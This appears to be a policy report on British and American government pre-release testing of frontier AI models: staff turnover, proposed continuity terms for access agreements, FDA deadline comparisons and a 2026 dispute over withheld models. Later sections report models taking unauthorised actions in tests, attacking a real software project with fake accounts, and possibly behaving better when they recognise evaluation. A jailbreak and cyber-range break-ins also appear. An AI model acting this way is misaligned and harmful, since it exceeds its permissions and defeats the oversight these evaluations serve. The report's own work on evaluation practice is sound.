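The White House was losing its AI advisers during the same months. David Sacks, who led on AI policy, stepped down in March, and PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* reported in July that nobody had replaced him. Sriram Krishnan, the senior adviser on AI, had planned to leave by the end of June. Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council was taking over much of their work, according to Axios. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, held his own technical meetings and had clashed with the Treasury secretary. A developer with a question about testing that summer could plausibly have gone to any of several people in Washington to settle it.

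Control of the centre was meanwhile moving towards the White House. In about April, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to help manage it. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and Kratsios. A White House official blamed the move on coordination problems with the Commerce Department, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relays a report by The Information. A month later, two former officials told the Associated Press that staff at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

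Some critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could give the centre more prominence and money. It might also help developers, who would deal with people who can make decisions. But an informal reporting line depends on the people involved, and a new chief of staff or cyber director could end it without telling the companies that had come to rely on it.

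### Changes at AISI and its parent department

Britain has had as much turnover, though most of the people leaving have stayed close to the institute. Ilott, a founding director of AISI, became the science department's interim director general for AI in August 2025. His government biography, *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*, lists the institute among his responsibilities in that post. Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, then took over as AISI's interim director. AISI confirmed the appointment only after a news site asked about it, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*.

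Beaumont returned to GCHQ in August 2026 and de Zoete replaced him. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) describes de Zoete as a long-standing government adviser who played a key role in setting up the institute. Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September for personal reasons. She stayed on as vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

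Ministers changed too. Liz Kendall had replaced Peter Kyle as science secretary by the time Britain signed the last of its three memoranda, with Google DeepMind. In July 2026, just over seven months into that memorandum's 36-month term, a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished both the post and the department. But Narayan kept the AI brief and gained the right to attend cabinet, according to IT Pro's *AI minister secures cabinet seat as DSIT merged with new business department*.

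It is unclear which part of government now holds the Google DeepMind memorandum. One signature in 2025 covered work that three departments now share. In its fact sheet of 22 July, the Cabinet Office announced that it was taking over AISI, AI strategy and the use of AI in the public sector, but it did not mention the memorandum. It probably now holds the section on AISI and at least part of the one on public services. The section on science fits better with the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, while the Government Digital Service, which modernises public services, went to the culture department.

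The Cabinet Office is almost certainly the right place for Google to call about testing. Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* describes Narayan as the minister best placed to coordinate the work, because he works across the Cabinet Office and the business department. This arrangement depends on Narayan keeping the job. A one-page letter naming the new holder would be more reliable, but the government does not appear to have published one.

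### Moves between governments and developers

Some of the trust between the two sides exists because people have worked for both. AISI's technical staff include former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, many of whom took a pay cut to join, according to Mint. *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* (Markson, 2025) reported that Leung was governance lead at OpenAI before joining the institute. Such recruits know how a launch works and which objections the security team will raise. They may also be slower to think badly of former colleagues, or may stand to gain from going back.

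People also move from government to AI companies. Matt Clifford, who had represented Rishi Sunak in preparing the Bletchley summit and later advised Keir Starmer on AI, accepted a global lobbying role at Anthropic in late summer 2026. He at first intended to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, called this a clear conflict of interest in a letter of 4 September (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, House of Commons, 2026). She asked whether some conflicts are too serious for recusal to solve.

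Clifford had resigned from ARIA by 7 September. Anthropic, which had recruited him, had said he would stay out of ARIA business involving the company, under an arrangement agreed with the business department. In *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), Liam Byrne, chair of the Business and Trade Committee, asked for the details and whether ministers would review the rules on such moves. Anthropic still left AISI out of its testing of Mythos 5.1 in September, though arranging tests may never have been part of Clifford's job.

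Britain's Business Appointment Rules govern what former ministers and officials may do after leaving office. When former prime minister Rishi Sunak became a paid adviser to Anthropic in 2025, ACOBA, the committee that reviewed such appointments, set conditions on the role (*Business Appointment Application*, 2025). For two years after leaving office, Sunak could not lobby the government for Anthropic, use government contacts to its advantage or advise it on government contracts. A ban on using privileged information had no end date. Anthropic confirmed that other staff would handle any dealings with the British government. Sunak had left office 14 months before the committee gave its advice, so the two-year conditions expired in the summer of 2026.

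These rules limit how far former officials can use their government relationships for a new employer. ACOBA defined lobbying as communicating with government to influence a decision, policy or contract in the employer's interest. If a former AISI official joined a developer and negotiated a shorter test of its next model, that might well count as lobbying. Resetting a password probably would not. A developer that loses a government contact therefore cannot safely restore the relationship by hiring the person who left, at least for a while.

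### Does turnover delay testing?

If access depends on particular people, it should falter when they leave. The table lists the main leadership changes and the next publicly known instance of access after each.

| Change | Known access afterwards |
|---|---|
| First US director leaves, early 2025 | OpenAI and Anthropic describe continuing work with the centre that September |
| AISI changes director, autumn 2025 | Google DeepMind signs its memorandum in December; AISI has Mythos and Fable before their release in 2026 |
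| US centre loses one director and gains another, April 2026 | Three more companies sign agreements by 5 May |
| US director resigns, July 2026 | Little is public, because the centre had largely stopped publishing |
| AISI changes department and director, July and August 2026 | AISI tests GPT-6 Astra before release in September, but does not get Mythos 5.1 |

The May agreements are the best evidence against the claim that access depends on particular people. The companies signed within two weeks of reports that Fall had replaced Burns, so the change of director evidently did not stop them. But officials who stayed had probably done most of the negotiating before then. Signing also does not show that the companies delivered models on time, and nobody has published how quickly the centre received models afterwards.

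The refusals AISI met in September are weak evidence that access depends on particular people, even though they came soon after a reorganisation and the appointment of a new director. There is a more direct explanation for the refusals involving the models Anthropic and OpenAI released on 22 September. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the White House had asked both companies to withhold these models from the institute until American officials had finished testing them. A better-connected director could hardly have overcome that request.

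Critics of the British reorganisation expected delays. Raconteur cites industry estimates that it could use up six months, and a warning from Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, that civil servants leave when faced with random reorganisations. These predictions were about AI policy in general. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra less than two months after the announcement, so the reorganisation did not stop its testing.

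One recorded delay from this period affected MPs rather than a developer. In the letter *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained that the committee had asked in July 2026 to meet AISI, heard nothing definite until September, and was then offered a date when Parliament was not sitting. The institute was changing director and department during those weeks, which may explain the slow reply, but Byrne gave no cause.

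No publicly documented testing delay can be traced to the departure of a particular contact. This is only slightly reassuring, because such a delay would be easy to miss. Directors and ministers make the news when they leave, but a company's safety staff and the government engineers they message every day are more likely to arrange the tests. Their departures rarely become public, and companies do not announce that an evaluation started late because somebody changed jobs. Britain's record is also a weak test of whether access depends on particular people, since Ilott, Leung and Narayan all kept a role in AI policy after their jobs changed.

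To settle the matter, a government would have to compare its access requests for many models, noting when it asked, when its evaluators first had working access, and who handled the request on each side. It could then see whether testing started later for models launched just after a change of contact. Neither government publishes these dates.

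## Writing terms that survive a change of contacts

When a contact leaves, the successor has to find out who is responsible on the other side, what the two sides agreed and how to log in. Continuity terms settle these matters in advance. The nine terms below would fit in the schedule to a memorandum or contract. Nobody has published data on how many days such terms save in AI testing, so the case for them rests on reasoning through the steps, with some support from long US experience with drug review deadlines.

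### Keeping a contact on each side

An agreement should identify each contact by office, such as "head of pre-release testing", and give the office a shared mailbox and a deputy. If the head leaves, the other side can keep writing to the same address. The deputy needs the authority to approve things, or decisions will still have to wait for a new head. The drawback is that one more person on each side has to attend the meetings and know about an unreleased model. The agreement should also require each side to name a successor within two business days if a reorganisation eliminates one of its offices.

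Each side should also tell the other when a contact is leaving, ideally ten business days ahead, so that the departing contact can introduce the successor and finish any open conversations. This isn't always possible, because people sometimes resign and lose their accounts the same afternoon, and one director of the US centre held the post for only four days. In such cases, the side losing the contact should give notice within one business day of the departure. Developers may not want a government to know that their safety staff are leaving, and the staff may want privacy too, so the notice should give only the date and the successor's name.

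A shared handover file saves new contacts the longest searches. It should contain the signed terms, the current list of tests, the filter settings from the last test, the name of the executive who approved the reduced-safeguard model, and any promises the contacts made by phone. Someone has to spend perhaps half an hour updating it after every meeting, and people will neglect this first in a busy week. The file is also an attractive target for thieves, so known weaknesses in the model belong in a separate, more secure store. Frank conversations make a good relationship useful, but some people will say less if they know that a colleague will write it down. The contacts should therefore record decisions and promises but leave out speculation.

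### Having testers and accounts ready

Security screening and checks for conflicts of interest can use up a short testing window. To avoid this, the government can keep a pool of testers whom the developer has already accepted and who have already signed the confidentiality terms. The pool should include the contact's deputy. If a test needs five people, a pool of eight allows for illness and resignations. The drawbacks are that the government screens people it may not use and has to repeat the checks about once a year, because testers change jobs and acquire shares. A larger pool also means more people could leak confidential information.

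Standing credentials are harder to justify. An account that is always open saves several days of setup, but someone who stole a login to a reduced-safeguard model could use it for months before anyone noticed. The self-expiring accounts that Charnock and colleagues recommend avoid this. A developer can combine the two approaches by separating the account from its permissions. It verifies each tester's identity once, issues a security key and keeps the account open with no access to any model. For each test, it turns on access to one model and sets a date when that access expires. The developer still has to maintain a dormant system and close the accounts of people who leave.

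Outside evaluators who work within a company have a deeper form of standing access. In 2026, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating after its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Charnock and colleagues write in their paper on embedded assessments that the investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They argue that agreeing on access before an incident makes the response faster. A government could ask that the accounts it uses before a launch also work after an incident.

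If the two sides agree on a scope in advance, they negotiate only what is new about each model. The scope lists the usual tests, the tools the model may use and the filters the developer will turn off. The two sides can borrow the general conditions from AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. A fixed list may go out of date, or a developer may refuse anything not on it. Reviewing the list every six months and reserving a fifth of the testing time for tests the evaluators choose would reduce both risks.

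*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial in which AISI tested an Anthropic model on questions about biology. OpenMined put the model and the questions in a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that neither side could look into. The enclave issued certificates proving that it had run only the code both sides had approved. After a change of contacts, a successor could use these certificates to check what had been approved without asking the person who left. Once everything was in place, the evaluation took less than two hours, but running a list of questions is much quicker than spending weeks trying to break a model's safeguards. Using the method on the largest models would also take a lot more engineering.

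The developer can likewise decide in advance what access it will give to whom. Kembery and Reed (2024), in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, found that companies often made these decisions ad hoc. They proposed that each company publish a policy with a table of user groups and types of access. Governments and AI safety institutes would have their own row, and the columns would range from a chat window to downloadable weights. The company would also commit to conditions for granting or withdrawing each type of access and identify who was accountable for the decision. A new employee could then look up whether a government may fine-tune a model instead of reopening the question with the security team. But the proposal lets the company fill in the table as it likes, so a government would still have to negotiate its own row.

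### Making sure testing starts on time

If notice is due a set number of days before launch, it may come too late when the launch date is moved earlier. A development milestone is a better trigger. The developer could notify the testing body within two business days of starting the final round of safety training, or of first giving the model to anyone outside the company, whichever comes first. A successor at the company can then see from the project's progress that notice is due, even if nobody has mentioned the government. However, the developer has to reveal a commercial secret earlier, sometimes about a model that it never releases. The parties may also disagree about when a milestone has been reached if the company trains its models continuously, so the agreement should define milestones in terms that the company's engineers already use.

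An escalation ladder sets out who receives a request next if the contact does not reply. After one business day without a reply, the request goes to the head of the office. After two more days it goes to the executive responsible for safety at the developer and the director of the testing body, and after another two to the chief executive and the minister. Charnock and colleagues propose a similar sequence for embedded assessments, from a senior employee responsible for safety to the board, and then to a government body if the company fails to act. Without deadlines, a new contact may wait a week out of politeness before approaching anyone senior. Using the ladder too often would annoy the people whose goodwill the testers need, so the parties can limit it to a few problems, such as a login that does not work, a missing model version or an unanswered request.

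The last term is a clock that starts only when access works, as in the sample annex. The clock should also stop if access breaks, and both contacts should record each start and stop in the handover file so that a successor does not have to rely on anyone's memory. The parties also have to define a successful run, perhaps as completing ten agreed tasks with the right filters off. Otherwise, testers could delay the start by complaining about trivial faults. This term makes the developer's launch date less predictable.

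### A worked example

This case and all its numbers are invented. A developer gives a government testing body 30 days with a model before release, the most that Executive Order 14409 provides for. The government's contact leaves on day 0. In one version the agreement is a bare memorandum of understanding, and in the other it includes the continuity terms. In both, each step starts only when the previous one has finished.

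| Step | Bare memorandum | With continuity terms |
|---|---|---|
| Find a successor | 4 days | 1 day, because the deputy takes over |
| Reread the confidentiality terms | 5 days | 0 days, because the deputy and testers have already signed |
| Set up credentials | 4 days | 1 day, to switch on existing accounts |
| Agree on the scope | 3 days | 2 days, to discuss what is new about this model |
| Days lost | 16 | 4 |
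| Days left for testing | 14 | 26 |

The terms save 12 days, and five of those days are saved because the testers signed the confidentiality terms in advance. A government that could get only one of the nine terms might therefore choose the pool of vetted testers.

The comparison understates how well the bare memorandum would work, because a competent successor would not do everything in sequence. If the last three steps run in parallel once the successor is in place, they take as long as the slowest, which is five days under the bare memorandum, and 21 days are left for testing. The continuity terms leave 27 days, so they save six days instead of 12. Good management can therefore make up about half of the time the terms save. But some steps have to wait for others. If the developer's lawyers refuse to issue credentials until the successor has accepted the confidentiality terms, the bare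 memorandum leaves only 17 days.

If all the steps run in sequence again and the developer's contact also leaves on day 0, the developer takes six days to find a replacement, while the government is still looking for its own. The replacement can find no record of who approved the reduced-safeguard model and needs another five days to get it approved again. The delay grows to 23 days, leaving seven for testing. With the continuity terms, deputies take over on both sides within a day, and the developer's deputy needs one more day to confirm the approval recorded in the file, which leaves 25 days for testing. The terms save more time in this case, 18 days, because under a bare memorandum neither newcomer has anyone to ask.

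In the last variation, the developer releases the model before the testing period ends. The agreement gives the testers 20 days, counted from the first successful trial run. The deputies have done their part by day 4, but the reduced-safeguard model keeps crashing, and the developer does not fix it until day 18. The 20 days should run until day 38, but the developer releases the model on day 30 as planned. The testers therefore get 12 days, eight fewer than the developer promised.

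If the clock had started on day 0, the file would show 30 days of access and no breach. Starting it at the first successful run reveals the shortfall and gives the government an exact figure to publish or use in its next negotiation, but it gives the government no control over the release. The ladder might have involved the chief executive and the minister by about day 9, but the chief executive could still decide to launch. A developer that wanted to make the promise harder to ignore could add the clock to its own release checklist, so that a named executive had to sign a waiver before launching early. That would make someone responsible for the decision, but a company under pressure from a competitor would probably find someone willing to sign.

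### Deadlines at the US drug regulator

In American drug regulation, written deadlines have survived heavy staff losses, and the results have been measured. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies pay fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and the agency commits to deadlines it negotiates with the industry every five years. According to the FDA's *Performance Report to Congress*, the agency currently aims to decide on 90% of applications for new drugs within ten months, or six if the drug has priority. For drugs with a new active ingredient, this period starts only after the agency has had 60 days to check that the application is complete enough to review. An access agreement follows the same principle if its testing period starts only once testers have working access.

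The FDA says that the programme has significantly reduced review times. The fees also paid for more reviewers, so it is hard to tell how much of the reduction came from the deadlines. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of earlier research, cites a study that attributed the faster reviews to extra staff, regardless of how they were funded. Another study it cites found that drug reviews took longer when the agency had more work. The deadlines did affect the timing of decisions, as approvals bunched just before them. Drugs approved then had a substantially different record on the market from other drugs, which raised concerns that reviewers had hurried. An AI tester with a fixed window could also be tempted to work less carefully in order to finish on time.

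The FDA lost more staff in 2025 than it had planned for. *FDA's drug and biologics centers report steep drop in headcount* (Eglovitch, 2025) reported net losses of 1,093 employees at the drug centre and 224 at the biologics centre in the fiscal year that ended that September. The agency said it lost one-fifth of its review staff in 2025 (Gingery, *US FDA Says One-Fifth Of Review Staff Lost In 2025*, 2026). The drug centre had five directors during the year (BioSpace, *Deep dive*, 2026).

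Most reviews still finished on time. The FDA met all ten of its review goals for applications received in fiscal 2024, some of which it decided during the cuts. For applications received in fiscal 2025, it was meeting eight of ten goals when the year ended. It blamed the two misses partly on staff losses, but the two categories had only seven and six decisions, so one late decision was enough to miss each goal. The FDA Group's *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses* (2026) summarises an analysis of 53 new drugs approved in 2025. Only two took more than 12 months after the agency accepted the application, both because it had extended the review to assess new data.

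Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA drug delays rise in Q3* (2025) reports that the FDA missed 11% of its deadlines in the third quarter of 2025, compared with an average of 4%, according to the investment bank RBC Capital Markets. But BioSpace's *6 FDA Decisions To Watch in Q1 2026* (2026) cites RBC as finding that the agency met only about 75% of its deadlines in the second half of the year. The 75% figure probably counts rejections as failures, even when they were issued on time. In the third quarter, RBC recorded 73% approvals, 15% rejections and 11% missed deadlines, which together account for nearly every case. On this reading, missed deadlines nearly tripled but remained fairly uncommon.

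Other work slipped further. The FDA published a report on its own hiring eight weeks late because of unexpected departures. It held a workshop on drug manufacturing almost six weeks after the deadline because the original speakers and policy staff had left or lost their jobs. It made 17 of its 44 planned hires. One company, Daré, shelved its plans for a late-stage trial when the agency did not give feedback within the usual time, according to Fierce Biotech's *'An unwinnable situation'*. Several of these tasks had written deadlines too, which were not enough to keep them on schedule. Short-staffed managers seem to have prioritized the deadlines that companies and Congress watched most closely.

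The full effect may take longer to appear. BioSpace's *Despite chaos and churn, FDA decisions hold mostly steady in H1 2026* (2026) counted 79 decisions in the first half of 2026, down from 85 a year earlier, although approvals of new drugs rose from 19 to 26. By then both centres had their sixth head since January 2025. One analyst told BioSpace that acting directors may spend much of their time getting up to speed, which leaves less time for reviews. Bilodeau's *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (2026) reported that in November the agency still had more than 1,000 open jobs and companies were finding the agency harder to deal with.

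The drug deadlines probably survived because they did not depend on any particular reviewer or director. That supports using continuity terms, but the same result is less likely in voluntary AI testing. A company cannot sell a new drug until the FDA approves it, so it has a strong incentive to submit a complete application early and to complain if the review is late, whereas an AI developer can launch without the test. The drug deadlines also bind the regulator, but the most important deadlines in AI testing have to bind the developer, which loses nothing if access starts late.

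Fees and law also support the drug deadlines. Companies that pay fees can hold the FDA to a timely review, as Fierce Pharma's *FDA staff cuts could disrupt drug reviews* explains. This arrangement still depended partly on staff. The 2025 cuts removed many of the people who negotiate the fees with the industry and threatened to breach the programme's legal conditions. AI developers pay no comparable fee for government testing, and neither AISI nor the US centre has a legal deadline to enforce.

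The drug regulator also handles thousands of submissions a year, enough to measure whether it is slowing down, and must publicly explain every goal it misses. A testing body that sees a few dozen models could not calculate meaningful percentages for each type of test, but it could publish a list of late starts with the reason for each. It could also borrow the FDA's rule for late changes, which lets the agency extend the deadline by three months, once per review, if a company submits major new data. An AI agreement could give testers one extension of, say, five days when a developer changes the model late. It should not copy the FDA's 30-day limit for answering formal disputes, which would use up the whole testing window in the example.

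### Could a newcomer start from the file?

Anyone judging an existing agreement can apply a short test: could a newcomer on each side start testing from the file alone? Each side picks a capable person who has never worked on the arrangement and gives them the agreement, its schedules and the handover file. The two newcomers may contact each other and the offices named in the file, but not the people who normally arrange access. They then try to set up a test of a model that is already on sale, so that a mistake exposes nothing secret. They should be able to find out:

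- which office to contact on the other side, and who its deputy is
- which testers can start today, and what they have signed
- which version of the model the developer will supply, and who can approve it without safeguards
- which tests the two sides have already agreed on
- what event starts the clock, and whom to call if nothing has happened after a day

The exercise ends when a trial run works. In the invented example, this takes four days with the continuity terms, which would be a reasonable target. If a newcomer has to ask a predecessor for help, the file has a gap, and the answer should be added the same day. Both sides need to take part, because even a government with perfect records could not proceed if nobody at the developer knew who could approve the model.

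Britain's memorandum with Google DeepMind names no such office, so it would fail at the first item. Unpublished documents may fill that gap. The institute and the company could find out whether they do within a week by asking two new employees to try.

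## When access is refused from above

Continuity terms help a new contact who does not know what the old one agreed, but they do little when someone more senior decides against an arrangement that the contacts on both sides know well. AISI was in roughly that position for six weeks in autumn 2026. Anthropic released a model without first giving it to the institute, and the White House then asked two companies to let American officials test their new models first.

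### The export restrictions of June 2026

The autumn dispute followed a harsher one that summer. On 9 June, Anthropic launched Fable 5, the public version of its Mythos 5 model. Three days later Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, ordered the company to suspend all foreign nationals' access to both models, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to the Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026).

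The government's reasons came out piecemeal. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, traces the order to an Amazon researcher who had found a jailbreak in Fable 5 that might help with cyberattacks. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding on to officials. According to Hendrix (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, Anthropic replied that models already on the market posed the same risk. iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* gives a different reason in its headline, and reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic.

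Two weeks after the order, Lutnick let named organisations use Mythos 5 without an export licence. The exemption covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 in July. To end the dispute, Anthropic had tightened its safeguards and offered the US government expanded early access, ITPro reported. The terms of that offer are not public, and nothing shows that it required Anthropic to keep models from other governments. But Anthropic had just learned that the US government could take its products off the market overnight, so it had good reason to treat later American requests as more than suggestions. RUSI also points out that governments can command what companies offer voluntarily.

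AISI kept its access throughout. It had both models before their June release and was running cyber tests on Mythos 5 in late July. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) points out that Anthropic had also restricted Mythos 5 to selected US organisations and still let AISI test it. It is not public whether AISI was on Lutnick's list.

### From 1 September to 12 October

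On 1 September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the public and Mythos 5.1 to approved partners. Anthropic describes them as the same model, with more permissive safeguards on biology and cybersecurity in Mythos. AISI could use Fable 5.1 like any other customer, but Fable's safeguards would block much of what AISI's evaluators need to measure. Anthropic said in its announcement that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations, and that the company was working with the US government to include international partners.

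About a week later, the Financial Times reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that AISI had not received Mythos 5.1 before the launch, although comparable American organisations had. A Cabinet Office spokesperson did not dispute the story, but told ITPro that AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and that "only last week" it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, later acknowledged the lack of access to Mythos 5.1 in a letter to the chair of a House of Commons committee.

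On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share their new models with AISI until American officials had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which Sean Cairncross leads. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes an unnamed senior administration official, who said that the companies were American and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". An unnamed British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg the next day.

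The official's claim seems to conflict with AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra a few weeks earlier. Both can be true if American officials had finished with Astra before AISI received it, but neither government has published the dates.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had dropped its request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) adds that representatives of President Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions about it. On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced in a London speech that Britain had worked with the US government to keep AISI's early access. According to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, Narayan credited a recent summit with King Charles III, where ministers and technology executives had been able to talk. LBC's *White House reinstates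 UK access to new AI models for safety tests* repeats the Telegraph's report that Narayan had lobbied for the change.

### What is on the record

Named officials have confirmed less of this story than the headlines suggest.

| Claim | Who supports it |
|---|---|
| AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 before release | Unnamed sources at first, then AISI's director in a letter |
| AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before release | The Cabinet Office, on the record |
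| The White House asked two companies to make AISI wait | Unnamed American and British officials |
| That request caused the Mythos 5.1 refusal | Press accounts; Anthropic has given no reason |
| The White House withdrew the request | The Telegraph; Narayan confirmed the restored access, but no American official has done so publicly |

The fourth claim is the weakest. LBC states that Washington's request led Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1, while Stan cites Politico's more cautious view that Anthropic appeared to have complied so far. But no published account gives the date of the White House's first request. If the White House first made the request for the models launched on 22 September, it cannot explain a decision made before 1 September.

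News reports also differ on how binding the request was. Some describe only a request, while others describe a requirement for White House approval or a ban. Nobody has published a legal order like the one in June, so the companies were probably free to refuse, though refusing might have damaged their relations with the government.

The press also wrongly called the refusal a first. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the Financial Times said no developer had previously kept a major model from AISI before launch. ITPro claimed only that Anthropic had never done so. Yet Claude 3 in 2024 and, as TIME established, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 had reportedly launched before AISI could test them. Mythos 5.1 may still have been the first major model withheld by a company that regularly gave AISI early access. Outsiders cannot check this,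 because ministers generally decline to say which models AISI has received.

### What the testers received afterwards

AISI had Google's Gemini 4 Argon by October, but the record for the other two companies is less complete. On 1 December, the institute published results for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI had released in mid-November. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the model, with its safeguards off, broke into a well-defended mock company network in every completed run. OpenAI must have helped, since ordinary customers cannot turn the safeguards off. But the results do not show that AISI had the model before its release. A typical run took about 15 hours, so the institute could have done all the testing in the two weeks after launch.

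OpenAI's help is still encouraging, because the AI Security Institute (AISI) had recently published an unflattering finding about one of the company's models. On 28 September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

There is no public evidence that AISI received Anthropic's November models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, before or after their release. As late as October, both organisations were examining why Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project during AISI's July tests. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two disagreed over whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because the models recognised they were being evaluated. AISI had evidently seen results from newer models, but this does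 not show which ones it had access to or when.

The European Union waited longer for less access. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 in the second week of September, after months of talks with Anthropic, and still had no access to Mythos 5.1, The Next Web reported. By then Mythos 5 was about three months old and a newer version was already in use. The American export restrictions may explain part of the delay, and negotiating terms with a new tester may explain the rest. Anthropic had given AISI an earlier version, Mythos Preview, by April, when the institute was the only government body outside the United States to test it, according to The Star. AISI published its findings six days after Anthropic announced that model. AISI's established testing relationship with Anthropic clearly helped it a good deal, even though it did not secure access to Mythos 5.1.

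### Why Washington might want to go first

The White House's stated aim was to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. This is sensible because a model that can break into a company network can also find weaknesses in government systems, and officials who have it first can repair some of them before others find them. Executive Order 14409 follows the same logic by giving the US government access before any trusted partner.

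AISI's experience gave officials another reason for caution. In its July tests, agents took 19 unauthorised actions, of which Mythos 5 took 17. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and disabled the developers' cyber safeguards, but an American official could still reasonably have asked whether the next model would be contained. On 1 October, AISI described security changes it had made to its evaluations and acknowledged that work remained.

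Security justifies a short delay better than an open-ended one. Giving a model to an allied testing body under strict confidentiality does not give it to attackers. The security argument is also weaker for models already on sale, as Opus 5.5, Sol and Luna were by the time the request became public. By then, anyone could use the ordinary versions to look for holes in American systems, and only the reduced-safeguard versions were still worth protecting. The order of testing has a drawback for the United States too. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who called the Mythos 5.1 decision a "worrying precedent", noted that AISI has more overall capacity than its American counterpart. If the better-equipped testers have to wait for the smaller team, more flaws may survive until launch.

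British officials feared a broader protectionist turn in which American companies aligned themselves with the Trump administration. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) describes a worry that only Washington would review frontier models. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, called the refusal "just the start of what is to come". McBride thinks Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and may see a British-led network of testing institutes as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. McBride therefore considers it unserious for Britain to build an AI strategy on AISI for more than the next two years.

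The June restrictions support this reading, since they cut off allies along with everyone else, but the October reversal counts against it. A government determined to keep frontier models in the country would probably not have backed down within three weeks of the request becoming public, and Google supplied Argon soon afterwards. Still, the reversal followed lobbying by one minister, and nobody has published terms that would stop the White House from making the same request next year.

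Withholding Mythos 5.1 may also have been a one-off decision by Anthropic. Ticong reports that after the July incident, the company paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened its containment and monitoring. It may not have been ready to give outside testers another powerful model. This explanation is harder to accept because the Financial Times found that comparable American organisations received Mythos 5.1. The new model was also safer than its predecessor in Anthropic's own simulations, taking severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, down from roughly 80%.

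When the refusal became known, The Next Web suggested judging it by Anthropic's next launch. At that launch, on 22 September, the White House's request covered both companies, so the refusal no longer looked like an isolated event. The evidence best supports the view that, in late September, officials were applying a rule that Americans test first. It does not show whether they adopted the rule for security, national advantage or both, and the reason for withholding Mythos 5.1 remains unknown.

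### What would have helped

No published account mentions a missing contact at Anthropic, so the continuity terms would have changed little. The vetted testers and dormant accounts would have gone unused because the model never arrived. The escalation ladder would have ended with a chief executive who had to weigh Britain's complaint against the White House's wishes. Early notice might have helped somewhat, because if Anthropic had told AISI about Mythos 5.1 at a development milestone, ministers could have started lobbying before the launch.

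A binding contract might also have helped a little. A company that receives an informal request from Washington could answer that it has already promised the model to AISI, and a contract would make this a better excuse than a non-binding memorandum does. But the administration could respond with an export order, and a British contract cannot require an American company to break American law.

Drafters therefore need the US government's agreement as well as the developer's. Britain once had such an agreement. In April 2024, AISI announced that it and its American counterpart would test advanced models jointly, exchange staff and share access to models. Both countries have since changed governments and renamed these bodies, and the agreement evidently did not protect AISI's access in September 2026.

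Unrelated disputes can also disrupt agreements between governments. Washington suspended the Tech Prosperity Deal of September 2025, under which the two testing bodies planned to exchange staff, after about three months. The Straits Times' *US suspends technology deal with Britain, FT reports* attributes the suspension to American frustration over British rules on food and industrial goods. A testing agreement would be safer as a separate document between the institutes and the White House cyber office, so that a dispute over food standards would not automatically suspend it.

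Britain's agreements with other countries cannot make up for refused access. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety* (2026) describes Britain's memorandum with Australia as covering shared expertise and joint research, but does not mention access to models. In any case, neither government controls the developers whose models AISI most needs.

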